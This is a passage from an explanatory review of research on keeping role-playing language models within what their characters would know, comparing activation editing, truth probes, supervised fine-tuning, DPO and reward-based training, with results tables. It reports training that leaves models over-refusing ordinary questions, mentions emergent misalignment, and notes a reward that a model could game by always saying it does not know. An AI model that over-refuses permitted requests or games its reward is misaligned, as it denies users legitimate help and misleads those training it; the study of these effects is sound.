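The researchers compared editing with prompting alone and with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on RoleRef's own sample replies. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, here between 7 and 8 billion. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps those weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, here 5 to 7 million. These are the average scores of four small models:

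| Method | Ordinary | Another universe | Contradicts the sheet | False fact | Missed event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| Editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.54 |

All three methods improved on prompting for every type of conflict. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary questions, while editing caused almost no decline. Over-refusal is a likely reason for the decline, and it becomes a larger problem when one model has to play many characters. But the score also covers style and accuracy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of over-refusal.

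Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Mistral 7B accounts for much of the damage from fine-tuning. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 1.88 to 1.58 with full fine-tuning and to 1.61 with LoRA, and it also became worse at questions about missed events. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.05 on ordinary questions with LoRA, and its score on missed events rose from 0.88 to 1.38, matching GPT-4o's. LoRA was the best method overall for this model, with an average of 1.63 against 1.54 for editing. The researchers used the same training settings for every model, and different settings might have suited Mistral better.

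Editing still left the models weak on missed events. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved only from 0.88 to 1.01. This may be because the method takes its direction from questions about other universes and edits only activations that already resemble that direction. If the model's activations for a question about Goldberry resemble those for an ordinary question, they will probably fall below the threshold and not be edited.

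The edited models also scored higher than the fully fine-tuned ones on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, for example 7.78 against 6.88 with Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and colleagues give no MT-Bench scores for the unedited models, so it is unclear whether editing itself did any harm. They also added the rejection direction from Llama 3.1 8B to the older Llama 3 8B. It worked about as well as that model's own direction, with an average of 1.53 against 1.52, so the two related models seem to represent refusal in similar ways.

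### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

In 1882, Charles Darwin would probably have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, and a model playing him will say that it does. Sturgeon and colleagues ask whether the role changes only what the model says or also what it treats as true internally. They use "belief" as shorthand for what the model treats as true internally, without claiming that models literally hold beliefs.

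They studied 15 characters, of whom ten were historical figures and five were general types such as a Renaissance adviser. For each, they wrote sets of 120 statements that varied in whether the statement is true today and whether the character would have accepted it. These are their examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
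| True today | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift. |

To measure what the model treats as true, the researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts. They then applied it to the statements about each character's era while the model was playing that character. If role-play changed what the model treats as true, the claim that the aether exists should score more like a true statement.

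The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B their characters in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the input suggested who the character was without giving a name.
- Supervised fine-tuning used LoRA and 300 replies that another model had written in character.
- Open Character Training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer replies that fitted this description over its own out-of-character replies, and then to describe itself as the character.

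They also compared these with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad material from one narrow area, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in many others.

After fine-tuning, Llama played the character convincingly. It identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, and a judge gave its worldview 86.8 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 59.0 for the system prompt. But the probe scores hardly changed. The table scales these scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The other columns show how often Llama stood by a false claim when told that many experts disagreed, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a related question.

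| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe scores are only roughly comparable, because the Open Character Training score is the rise relative to similar falsehoods the character would have rejected, and the emergent misalignment score comes from false claims about historical atrocities. The difference between fine-tuning and the deeper methods is still clear in the model's behavior.

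In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned Darwin asserts that the aether carries light. When the user objects, he withdraws the claim, explaining that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The fine-tuned models stood by 65% of the claims that were true and accepted in the character's time, compared with 14% of the false ones. The prompt describes Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, which could explain his retreat, but modesty alone would make characters retreat from true claims just as often. The model's knowledge of the world was still influencing which claims the character would defend.

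The training data makes the small change in the probe less surprising. All 15 characters answered the same 300 prompts, which included "Who are you?" and a question about a smell that brings back memories. Training on such replies teaches the model a character's voice but rarely requires it to say anything false about science. Adding more data of this kind didn't change the model's behavior much. After training on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace, Llama stood by her false beliefs only 3% of the time.

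Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, also found that whether a model convincingly identifies as a character is a poor guide to the rest of its performance. They made GPT-4.1 play Lord Voldemort in four ways, and every version introduced itself as him. But one fine-tuned version insisted that it must have mastered Python on its travels.

### Knowledge that the character rejects or lacks

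The statements that matter for a character's cognitive boundary are truths the character would not accept, such as continental drift for Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues found no clear sign, in either Llama or Qwen, that fine-tuning made the model treat these truths as false internally. The fine-tuned models could deny a modern truth in character while their activations still represented it as true.

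The evidence for prompted characters is weaker. The researchers report that prompting didn't suppress such truths either, but they measured this at layer 30 of Llama. In their own check, the probe at that layer did no better than chance at telling true from false statements in chat format. The probe worked well at layer 56, where they measured fine-tuning.

Open Character Training did change how Llama treated modern truths. The probe's scores for truths the character would have rejected fell relative to its scores for truths the character would have accepted, and the model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original. A developer might welcome this in a model that plays only Darwin, but it could do harm in one that also has to play a present-day geologist.

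Rejecting a claim is also different from never having heard of it. Darwin could have considered continental drift and thought it false, but he had no opinion on whether DNA carries genes. A truth probe scores claims only on a scale from false to true, so it has no separate score for ignorance. A model might portray Darwin's ignorance of DNA perfectly without changing the probe's score.

Sturgeon and colleagues did find information about the character's beliefs that was separate from truth. They trained another probe to distinguish false statements the character would have accepted from false ones it would have rejected, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so moving the activations along one hardly affects the reading on the other. This suggests that a model can represent what Darwin would have accepted separately from what is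 true. However, the probe may have relied on simpler cues such as style and plausibility, which tend to differ between outdated theories and invented falsehoods.

### What a probe can show about suppressed knowledge

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations even when the character denies having it, but not that the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany the property it is meant to detect, and that later layers may not use the property at all. For example, the probe for dead people could partly be detecting old-fashioned names.

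*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a true-or-false probe for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers broke the probe's direction into smaller features and removed some of them from the model's activations. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Much of the information the probe detected therefore had little influence on the model's answers.

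A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information can be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. To tell whether Einstein was dead in 1950, a model has to compare that year with the year of his death. Both dates could be in the activations even if no weighted sum of those activations gives the answer. The probes in RoleRef are less limited because they are small neural networks with a middle layer of 512 units, although Liu and colleagues call them linear. Such networks can detect more complicated patterns if they have enough examples.

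Role-play makes truth probes harder to interpret because it changes the text before a statement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that these probes often respond to context that should not affect whether a statement is true. Sturgeon and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing groups of statements under the same prompt, since the chat format alone shifts all the scores. Their probe might still respond to how plausible a claim sounds in Victorian England, and they acknowledge that it may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

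Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. When Liu and colleagues added the rejection direction, their models handled conflicting questions better, so the direction has some effect on behavior. They didn't compare it with a random direction of the same size. They also didn't test whether it represents the limits of a character's knowledge or only a general readiness to refuse.

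None of these experiments looked for the suppressed answer in the model's activations. Researchers could train a probe to read a president's name from them, then apply it while the model, playing Marie Curie, says that she doesn't know. If the probe found the name, the model would have retrieved the answer and held it back. If it didn't, the role might have stopped the model from retrieving the name, or the probe might have missed it. The difference matters because a retrieved answer could still influence the rest of the reply. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) told models to forecast events using only what was known before a given date, and found that instructions to ignore knowledge do not reliably remove its influence.

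## How are models trained to act out ignorance?

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work reliably, so researchers also train models on examples of characters who don't know something. Shao and colleagues, who were among the first to do this, call the aim "knowledge forgetting" but also describe their trained models as "pretending to be unaware." The second description is probably more accurate, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changes what a model says in character far more than what it treats as true.

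Biographies and novels contain few suitable examples, because hardly anyone in them asks a character about something from another century. Researchers have to invent questions the character can't answer and decide how it should reply. The main methods differ in where these questions come from and in how training uses the replies.

### Protective scenes

For Character-LLM, in 2023, Shao and colleagues trained a separate model for each of nine characters:

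1. They used the character's Wikipedia page as its profile.
2. GPT-3.5 read part of the profile and outlined 20 scenes that could have taken place in that period of the character's life.
3. GPT-3.5 turned each outline into a script, which included the thoughts of the main character but not those of anyone else.
4. GPT-3.5 also wrote fewer than 100 "protective scenes," in which someone presses the character on things it cannot know.
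5. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA 7B, on all the scenes.

In one of the ordinary scenes, Beethoven's father tells him to practice harder so he can become a child prodigy like Leopold Mozart's children. The boy thinks he would rather play because he loves music.

The prompt for protective scenes specifies a conversation between a performer playing the character and someone with a name such as Lily or Miles, who subtly tries to provoke the performer into saying things the real character would not, such as by asking about people the character never knew or things that did not exist at the time. If the real character would lose patience, the performer has to show it. For example, Lily might ask Beethoven which of his symphonies sounds best through headphones. He would say that he doesn't know the word, and he might snap at her when she asks again. The repeated questioning is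 useful because real users often don't accept a first refusal.

Each character had between 1,400 scenes (Cleopatra, Spartacus and Lord Voldemort) and 2,200 (Martin Luther King), so protective scenes made up at most about 7% of the training data. Training one character took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Shao and colleagues trained a separate model for each character so that knowledge from one role could not appear in another, and their early tests suggested that this made the role-play more accurate.

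They report that a small number of protective scenes is enough for a model to handle new provoking questions, without harming its other abilities. The evidence for this is thin. Their main example is a single question, about quicksort, and the Beethoven model acted confused by it only when its training included protective scenes. Computers are such an obvious topic for a protective scene that its training may have included something similar.

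The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate how well each model avoided showing knowledge its character lacked. They compared their models with other systems, such as ChatGPT, but gave no ratings for models trained without protective scenes. Most of the interview questions were about the character's past, relationships, preferences and views, so they probably did little to test whether a model would reveal such knowledge.

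Protective scenes also don't prevent a model from inventing memories. When asked about his parents, the model trained to play Beethoven answers that his mother supported him in his early years in Vienna by working as a seamstress. Beethoven's mother actually died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna.

### Questions meant for another character

A service with thousands of characters could hardly train a model for each. Lu and colleagues designed Ditto, in 2024, to teach one model to play many characters, using training data that the model writes itself:

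1. The researchers collected profiles of 3,902 characters from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata.
2. For each character, they picked a second one at random and showed the model both profiles. The model wrote questions that one of the two could answer and the other could not.
3. The model answered the questions in character, with the character's full profile in its prompt. The prompt told it to refuse unsuitable questions in the character's voice and explain why.
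4. The researchers replaced the full profile with a brief introduction and fine-tuned the model on the resulting dialogues.

For example, the training data for Alice from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* pairs a question about the Cheshire Cat with an answer and a question about the American cartoon *Family Guy* with a refusal. In both cases the training input introduces Alice only briefly.

Hiding the profile during training makes the model rely on what it has already learned about Alice. It also makes the limits of her knowledge harder to identify, because the model could compare the question with her profile when it wrote the refusal, but now has to learn to give the same refusal from little more than her name.

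The instruction to explain each refusal encourages replies such as "That program was made long after my time," which would be marked wrong on RoleKE-Bench, the test with planted errors.

### What Ditto improved

To test the trained models, Lu and colleagues created WikiRoleEval, a benchmark with 100 new characters and 498 questions in English and Chinese. GPT-4 Turbo scores the replies on three measures. Role consistency is the share of dialogues in which the judge can pick out the character from four candidates. Knowledge is a score from 1 to 10 for how well the replies agree with facts given to the judge. Rejection is the model's accuracy in refusing the right questions, based on human labels of what each character could know.

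| Model | Role consistency, before and after Ditto | Knowledge, before and after | Rejection, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.60, 0.78 | 3.13, 3.81 | 0.65, 0.73 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.52, 0.82 | 3.87, 4.97 | 0.70, 0.76 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.52, 0.90 | 4.15, 6.03 | 0.68, 0.80 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.54, 0.90 | 4.92, 6.64 | 0.67, 0.82 |

Ditto raised every score, but it improved consistency much more than rejection. The largest model's consistency rose by 36 percentage points and its rejection by 15. Its rejection score was then level with GPT-3.5's (0.81) and close to GPT-4's (0.85). In a further experiment with dialogues written by larger and smaller models, a character's identity was again easier to copy than the limits of its knowledge.

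These gains probably overstate what Ditto would add to an ordinary chat model, because Lu and colleagues started from versions of Qwen without the usual role-play training. The gains were also larger in English than in Chinese. The 72B model's rejection score rose from 0.68 to 0.87 in English and from 0.66 to 0.73 in Chinese. The 7B model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 in English but fell from 0.69 to 0.64 in Chinese.

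The single Rejection score seems to cover both refusing questions about what the character can't know and answering questions about what it can. A model that refuses too often could therefore get the same score as one that refuses too rarely.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement required training. When the untrained 1.8B model answered the test questions using Ditto's prompt for writing training replies, it scored 0.79 on rejection with the character's profile and 0.73 without the profile. After training, the same model scored 0.73 with only a brief introduction. For a model of this size, training may have done little more than replace the prompt's instruction to refuse.

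### Altered facts

Pairing characters at random produces mostly easy questions. Two characters drawn from almost 4,000 seldom share a fictional world, so the unsuitable question will usually be as clearly out of place as a question about *Family Guy* is for Alice. Harder questions, such as whether Hermione saw Harry receive his Invisibility Cloak, will be rare because they require two characters from the same story.

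Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ERABAL*, wanted questions that lie closer to what the character knows. They had GPT-4 write conversations in which about 65% of the questions contain a trap:

1. GPT-4 takes a passage from the character's profile and changes a fact in it.
2. It writes a question that takes the false version for granted.
3. It writes a true reply based on the original passage and a false reply based on the altered one. A separate check confirms that each reply is what it should be.
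4. The researchers replace the profile with a short description and fine-tune a model on the true replies.
5. They then train the model to prefer each true reply to its false counterpart.

For example, GPT-4 might take the fact that Newton ran the Royal Mint, change the Mint to the Bank of England, and ask him what he enjoyed most about running the bank. In the true reply, Newton objects that he ran the Mint, while in the false one he recalls happy years at the bank.

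### How preference training works

The last step uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on what it should say, while DPO also uses an example of what it should not say. For a conversation x with a true reply y⁺ and a false reply y⁻, DPO compares how much the probability of each has changed during training:

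M = log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(βM),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that governs how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as M grows. With β = 0.1, three possible changes in Newton's replies would have these effects:

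| Probability of the true reply | Probability of the false reply | M | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 | 0.693 |
| Doubles | Halves | 1.39 | 0.626 |
| Halves | Falls to an eighth | 1.39 | 0.626 |

The last two changes reduce the loss equally, even though one of them makes Newton less likely to say that he ran the Mint. *ACTOR* (2026) points out this weakness. It uses DPO to train a model to prefer what a character did in a novel to actions the character would not take, and it warns that DPO may widen the gap between their probabilities without making the right action more likely. ERABAL partly guards against this because its supervised stage first makes the true replies more likely.

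*ACTOR* also limits the model's input to the part of the story before the action, so that the character can't use later events. The input still includes earlier scenes that the character didn't witness.

### What ERABAL improved

Tang and colleagues tested their method on WikiRoleEval. For comparison, they also trained models on questions paired in Ditto's way:

| Model and training | Role consistency | Knowledge | Rejection |
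|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 13B, no further training | 0.70 | 4.33 | 0.72 |
| With Ditto-style questions | 0.79 | 5.14 | 0.77 |
| With ERABAL, supervised stage only | 0.92 | 6.22 | 0.84 |
| With ERABAL, both stages | 0.94 | 6.33 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B, no further training | 0.73 | 5.17 | 0.77 |
| With Ditto-style questions | 0.81 | 5.80 | 0.83 |
| With ERABAL, supervised stage only | 0.92 | 6.39 | 0.85 |
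| With ERABAL, both stages | 0.93 | 6.45 | 0.89 |

The supervised stage accounts for most of the improvement. DPO raised the rejection score by four points for both models but hardly changed the other scores. The comparison is a little unfair to Ditto, because Tang and colleagues could not get the original data and used at most 190 characters instead of 3,902.

They also tested Character-LLM on the English part of WikiRoleEval, where it scored 0.77 on rejection, below the untrained Mistral 7B's 0.81. Shao and colleagues had trained models for only nine characters, so most roles in this test were new to the models. This suggests that protective training for one character does not transfer well to others, but it doesn't show how well the Beethoven model plays Beethoven.

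ERABAL's "boundary" questions test whether a character corrects a false claim about something he knows, not whether he is ignorant of something. Newton knows he didn't run the Bank of England, so he should correct a question that assumes he did. In RoleKE-Bench's terms, the question contains a known error. Tang and colleagues also make this distinction in their diagram of a character's knowledge, which places boundary questions around the edge and "unknown" questions, which the character should refuse, outside it. Rejection still improved, perhaps because a model that learns to doubt what a question assumes about Newton's career also learns to doubt a question that assumes he owns a smartphone.

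It is harder to tell whether ERABAL improved the skill it was meant to improve. On a separate test with 90 new characters and trap questions, Baichuan2's score rose from 0.44 to 0.62 and Mistral's from 0.45 to 0.61. But this score again measures only whether GPT-4 could pick out the character from four candidates, so a reply could score well by sounding like Newton even if it accepted the false premise that he ran the bank.

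Training did not raise either model's CharacterEval score for avoiding knowledge the character shouldn't have. After both stages, the score went from 2.80 to 2.78 for Baichuan2 and from 2.53 to 2.51 for Mistral. Both models also scored lower on empathy and communication skills, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the role-play training.

The training data is also imperfect. In the tenth of the dialogues that annotators checked, 80% of the trap questions contained the false information and 74% concealed it completely. Tang and colleagues consider the failures harmless because they amount to ordinary role-play, and this seems right as long as the replies are true.

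### Rewards instead of sample replies

A model playing Beethoven could express confusion about quicksort in many ways, but supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce the wording of one sample reply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

A popular version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several replies to the same question, and each gets a reward R. The advantage of a reply is

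A = (R − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last reply more likely and the first less likely.

GRPO works well in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but role-play has no single correct reply. *RAIDEN-R1* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to find something checkable, and it based the reward on specific items of information about the role. On two measures of what a character should remember, its 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.0% for knowledge of the character's script and 88.7% for memory of the conversation.

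*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model state what it is paying attention to before it replies. The model chooses from ten labels, such as knowledge, worldview, emotion and memory, and adds a short note to each label it chooses. One test character is a birthday cake that turned evil after a boy threw it away. When a user asks what kind of cake it was originally, the model chooses the label "knowledge," adds the note "original form," and replies that it was a fresh cream fruit cake.

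Three rewards follow from this, all of which a program can calculate:

| Reward | What the program checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether the labels match the reference labels exactly | 0.4 |
| Note | How many words the notes share with the reference notes | 0.2 |
| Reply | How much wording the reply shares with a reference reply | 0.2 |

Some characters are harder to play than others, which affects their rewards. Suppose that replies by a plain-spoken shopkeeper usually earn 0.6 for overlap with the reference and replies by an eccentric villain usually earn 0.3. A reward of 0.4 is poor for the shopkeeper and good for the villain. Character-R1 therefore adjusts each reward for the character:

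adjusted reward = (r − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the running mean and variance of that reward for that character, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for both characters, the same 0.4 would become −2 for the shopkeeper and 1 for the villain. Since many characters have too few examples for a reliable average, the researchers sort them into seven groups with similar profiles and calculate the averages for each group.

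They trained on only 650 examples from CharacterBench and tested on the same benchmark, which scores replies from 1 to 5. With Qwen2.5 7B, the results were:

| Training | Boundary consistency | Factual accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 2.36 | 3.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.87 | 2.17 | 4.02 |
| Character-R1 | 4.02 | 2.69 | 4.44 |
| Without the adjustment for characters | 4.07 | 2.56 | 4.29 |
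| Without the rewards for labels and notes | 3.88 | 2.42 | 4.23 |
| Without the reward for the reply | 3.90 | 2.30 | 4.24 |

Supervised fine-tuning slightly improved the model's handling of the cognitive boundary but made its facts less accurate. Character-R1 improved both. The adjustment for characters improved the model's facts and memory but slightly weakened its handling of the boundary. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained less, with its boundary score rising from 3.89 to 3.98.

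The ten labels correspond to what CharacterBench measures, so the model learned to recognize which aspect of role-play a question was testing. This could give it an advantage on CharacterBench that it would not have in ordinary conversation. It also complicates comparisons with other models. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on 107,700 examples from *RoleMRC* (2025) scored only 3.78 for boundary consistency, but its training was not tailored to CharacterBench.

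### Separating style from logic

GRPO has a weakness when used for role-play because it compares replies only with one another. If a model playing Beethoven writes four sensible replies that all sound like a chatbot, the best one still gets a positive advantage, so training makes the chatbot's style more likely. *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem while building on Character-R1's rewards.

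CRPO divides the rewards into two groups, one for the task and one for style. It compares task rewards within the group of replies, as GRPO does, since some questions are harder than others. It compares style rewards with the character's own average from earlier in training. If all four replies sound less like Beethoven than usual, all four get a negative advantage for style. The combined advantage is

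A = λA_task + (1 − λ)A_style,

where λ sets the balance between the two.

CRPO also adds one reply that the model writes without any instructions about its character. This reply sounds generic and gets a low style reward, so the in-character replies score better by comparison. This could also help the model stay within what the character knows. Without a role, a model asked how to write a quicksort would simply explain it, so training the model away from the generic reply may also train it away from giving the explanation. But the generic reply gets a low reward because of its style, not because of what it reveals.

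A further component reduces the size of a training step when the model can hardly tell the character's reply from the generic one. It calculates

p = π(y|x) / [π(y|x) + π(g|x)],

where y is the character's reply and g the generic one, and then the uncertainty

H = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

If the two replies are equally likely, p is 0.5 and H is at its maximum of 0.69. If the character's reply is nine times as likely as the other, H falls to 0.33. CRPO multiplies the advantage by (1 − γH), where γ is a positive constant, so the model learns less from a reply when H is high. CRPO also lets the model move further from its original state for characters that are hard to play.

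These are the results for Qwen3 8B on CharacterBench, again after training on 650 examples. PPO is an older, general-purpose form of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Boundary consistency | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.76 | 2.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.93 | 2.22 |
| GRPO | 4.13 | 2.46 |
| Character-R1 | 4.18 | 2.49 |
| PPO | 4.20 | 2.24 |
| CRPO | 4.31 | 2.58 |
| CRPO without separate rewards for task and style | 4.07 | 2.49 |
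| CRPO without the generic reply | 4.19 | 2.49 |
| CRPO without the uncertainty component | 4.25 | 2.55 |

CRPO had the best boundary score of the methods tested on this model, but PPO, which was not designed specifically for role-play, achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. PPO's factual accuracy fell, however, while CRPO's rose. With Llama 3.2 3B, CRPO had a boundary score of 4.18, the same as another recent general-purpose method. Claude 4 Opus, which had no such training, scored 4.40.

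In the researchers' own results, separating task from style did more to keep models within their characters' knowledge than the uncertainty component did, although they credit the latter. Removing the separation lowered the boundary score by 0.24, while removing the uncertainty component lowered it by less than 0.06.

Their main example of a well-kept knowledge boundary also involves only things the character could know. Xiaoming, a young woman who sells sweet potatoes in Ho Chi Minh City, has told a user that she gets no holidays. When the user then suggests that her schedule must be flexible, a model trained with another method agrees, while the CRPO model repeats that she has no holidays and works every day. The CRPO model's reply shows good memory, because it corrects a false premise about her own life.

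### Does any reward target ignorance?

None of the rewards in Character-R1 or CRPO directly checks whether a reply reveals something the character does not know. Character-R1's "worldview" label comes closest, since its definition includes the character's era and what the character cannot know. But the label describes the focus of the model's reasoning, not the content of its reply.

Suppose a model playing Beethoven chooses this label, notes that computers don't exist yet, and then explains quicksort anyway. It could still earn the full reward for its label and note, which make up three-quarters of the total weight, and lose only the reward for resembling the reference reply. In Han and colleagues' terms, the method mostly rewards boundary awareness, while the common failure is in compliance.

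The label may still help indirectly because the model writes it before the reply. GPT-4o's compliance rose sharply when Han and colleagues left its own denial in the conversation, and a note that computers don't exist yet could work the same way. Removing the rewards for labels and notes lowered Character-R1's boundary score, which would fit this explanation.

*MOA*, from December 2025, names three rewards, for basic dialogue, knowledge of the persona and style. None is specifically for ignorance, but the persona knowledge reward could penalize a reply in which Beethoven explains quicksort, because it scores how well a reply fits the character and its knowledge.

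Outside role-play, some methods reward a model for admitting ignorance. *BAPO* (2026) trains AI agents that search for information. The model attempts each question several times, and if every attempt is wrong, "I don't know" earns a reward. A model could exploit this by always giving up, so BAPO can switch the reward off during training, depending partly on how often the model says it doesn't know.

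This method would have to change to work for a model playing Shakespeare. The model can easily answer a question about smartphone batteries, so at least one of its attempts would be correct and "I don't know" would never earn the reward. The reward would have to depend on whether Shakespeare could know the answer, and someone would have to supply that information for every question and character.

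In September 2026, Han and colleagues still left for future work a training objective that penalizes facts beyond the character's knowledge, fine-tuning, and limits on what the model can write as it generates a reply. Zhang's twin scenes, from the study with the two mechanics, could provide such a penalty without a judge model. Each scene records what the character could hear and understand, so a program can check whether a reply names a hidden object. In the control scenes, the character does hear the remark, so the same program could penalize a reply in which the character claims to have heard nothing.

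## Why is it hard to keep many characters' boundaries in one model?

A model that plays both Hermione Granger and Gandalf should be able to say who murdered Harry Potter's parents when it plays Hermione, but not when it plays Gandalf. If it played only Gandalf, it could learn to refuse every question about Harry Potter. With both roles, it has to consider the character as well as the question, which is why Han and colleagues call boundary compliance "role-conditioned."

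In role-play, whether a model should answer a question can depend on the character it is playing. This gives it far more to learn than ordinary refusal training, where each question has one right treatment for a given model. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a common method of ordinary refusal training, R-tuning, which finds the questions a model answers wrongly and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. Suppose a role-play service offers the 3,902 characters in Ditto's training data and users ask about 1,000 subjects, making about 3.9 million combinations of character and subject. Ditto's 36,164 training replies could cover less than 1% of these, so the model has to work out the rest from what it knows about each character.

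### A rule that ignores the character

Suppose 100 characters can be asked who murdered Harry's parents, and 30 of them know. A rule based only on the question must treat all 100 alike. Always refusing is right for 70 characters and always answering is right for 30, so the rule can't be right more than 70% of the time. If a share p of the characters knows the answer, the limit is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is lowest when half of them know.

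Most models take some account of the character. Let s(c, q) measure how strongly a model leans toward refusal when character c gets question q, and let b be a general readiness to refuse that is the same for every character. The model refuses when

s(c, q) + b > 0.

Training on many refusals can raise b without making s any better at telling Hermione from Gandalf. With invented figures, the effect on the 100 characters might look like this:

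| General push toward refusal | Leaks, among the 70 who don't know | Over-refusals, among the 30 who know | Right replies out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3 | 67 |
| Moderate | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Strong | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The moderate push is worthwhile, but it quadruples the number of characters who deny something they know. The strong push returns the model to the rule that ignores the character. Only a better s can reduce both kinds of error at once.

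There is some evidence that training pushes models toward refusal in general. Fine-tuning on RoleRef, which contains many refusals, made small models worse at ordinary questions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 matched sets of examples. It concludes that both begin with the same commitment to refuse, and that the model then determines the type of refusal. If in-character refusals also begin this way, teaching a model to refuse as Gandalf could make it more likely to refuse as Hermione. The study did not examine role-play, so this is only a plausible extension.

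A single readiness to refuse can't fully explain when a model declines to act. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for refusing adversarial requests from 42.5 to 73.5. The same training cut its score for recognizing that none of the available software tools suited a task from 79.7 to 9.0.

A test can reveal a model's general tendency to answer or refuse only if it includes both questions that the character can answer and questions that it can't. *Staying In Character* has 2,442 of the first kind and 1,944 of the second. Asking historical characters about smartphones doesn't show whether a model considers the character at all, because refusing is right for every one of them.

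Training data can also force a model to consider the character. Liu and colleagues took ordinary questions written for one character and reused them for characters from other series, with a refusal as the correct reply. RoleRef has 16,455 such refusals and 11,838 ordinary questions, so the wording of a question doesn't determine whether the model should answer or refuse. But a model can get these items right just by checking whether the names in the question belong to the character's series. Only 2,104 of the 44,763 items, less than 5%, concern events that the character missed, where two characters from the same book may need different replies.

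### A voice is easier to copy than a limit

One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model how a character talks but not what the character doesn't know. The main evidence comes from an experiment that Lu and colleagues call cross-supervision. They had four sizes of Qwen, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, each write a set of dialogues, and trained all four sizes on every set rather than each only on its own. They then compared each trained model (the student) with the model that had written its training data (the supervisor).

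Every student was at least as recognizable in its roles as its supervisor, even when the supervisor was much smaller. But the students scored below their supervisors on knowledge of the character and on rejecting unsuitable questions. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can easily learn the format of role-play from poor examples, but that imitation makes its knowledge and its rejection of unsuitable questions worse.

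The comparison was not equal, because the supervisors had the character's full profile in their input and the students had only a brief introduction. For the smallest model, the researchers also measured what happens when the supervisor loses the profile:

| Qwen 1.8B | Role consistency | Knowledge (1 to 10) | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supervisor, with the profile | 0.77 | 4.40 | 0.79 |
| Same prompt, without the profile | 0.76 | 3.77 | 0.73 |
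| As student, trained on its own dialogues | 0.78 | 3.81 | 0.73 |

The student scores almost the same as a supervisor without the profile. At this model size, the missing profile accounts for the whole drop in rejection, and imitation did no visible harm. Role consistency held up because it hardly depends on the profile. Similar figures for the larger models would show whether the same is true of them.

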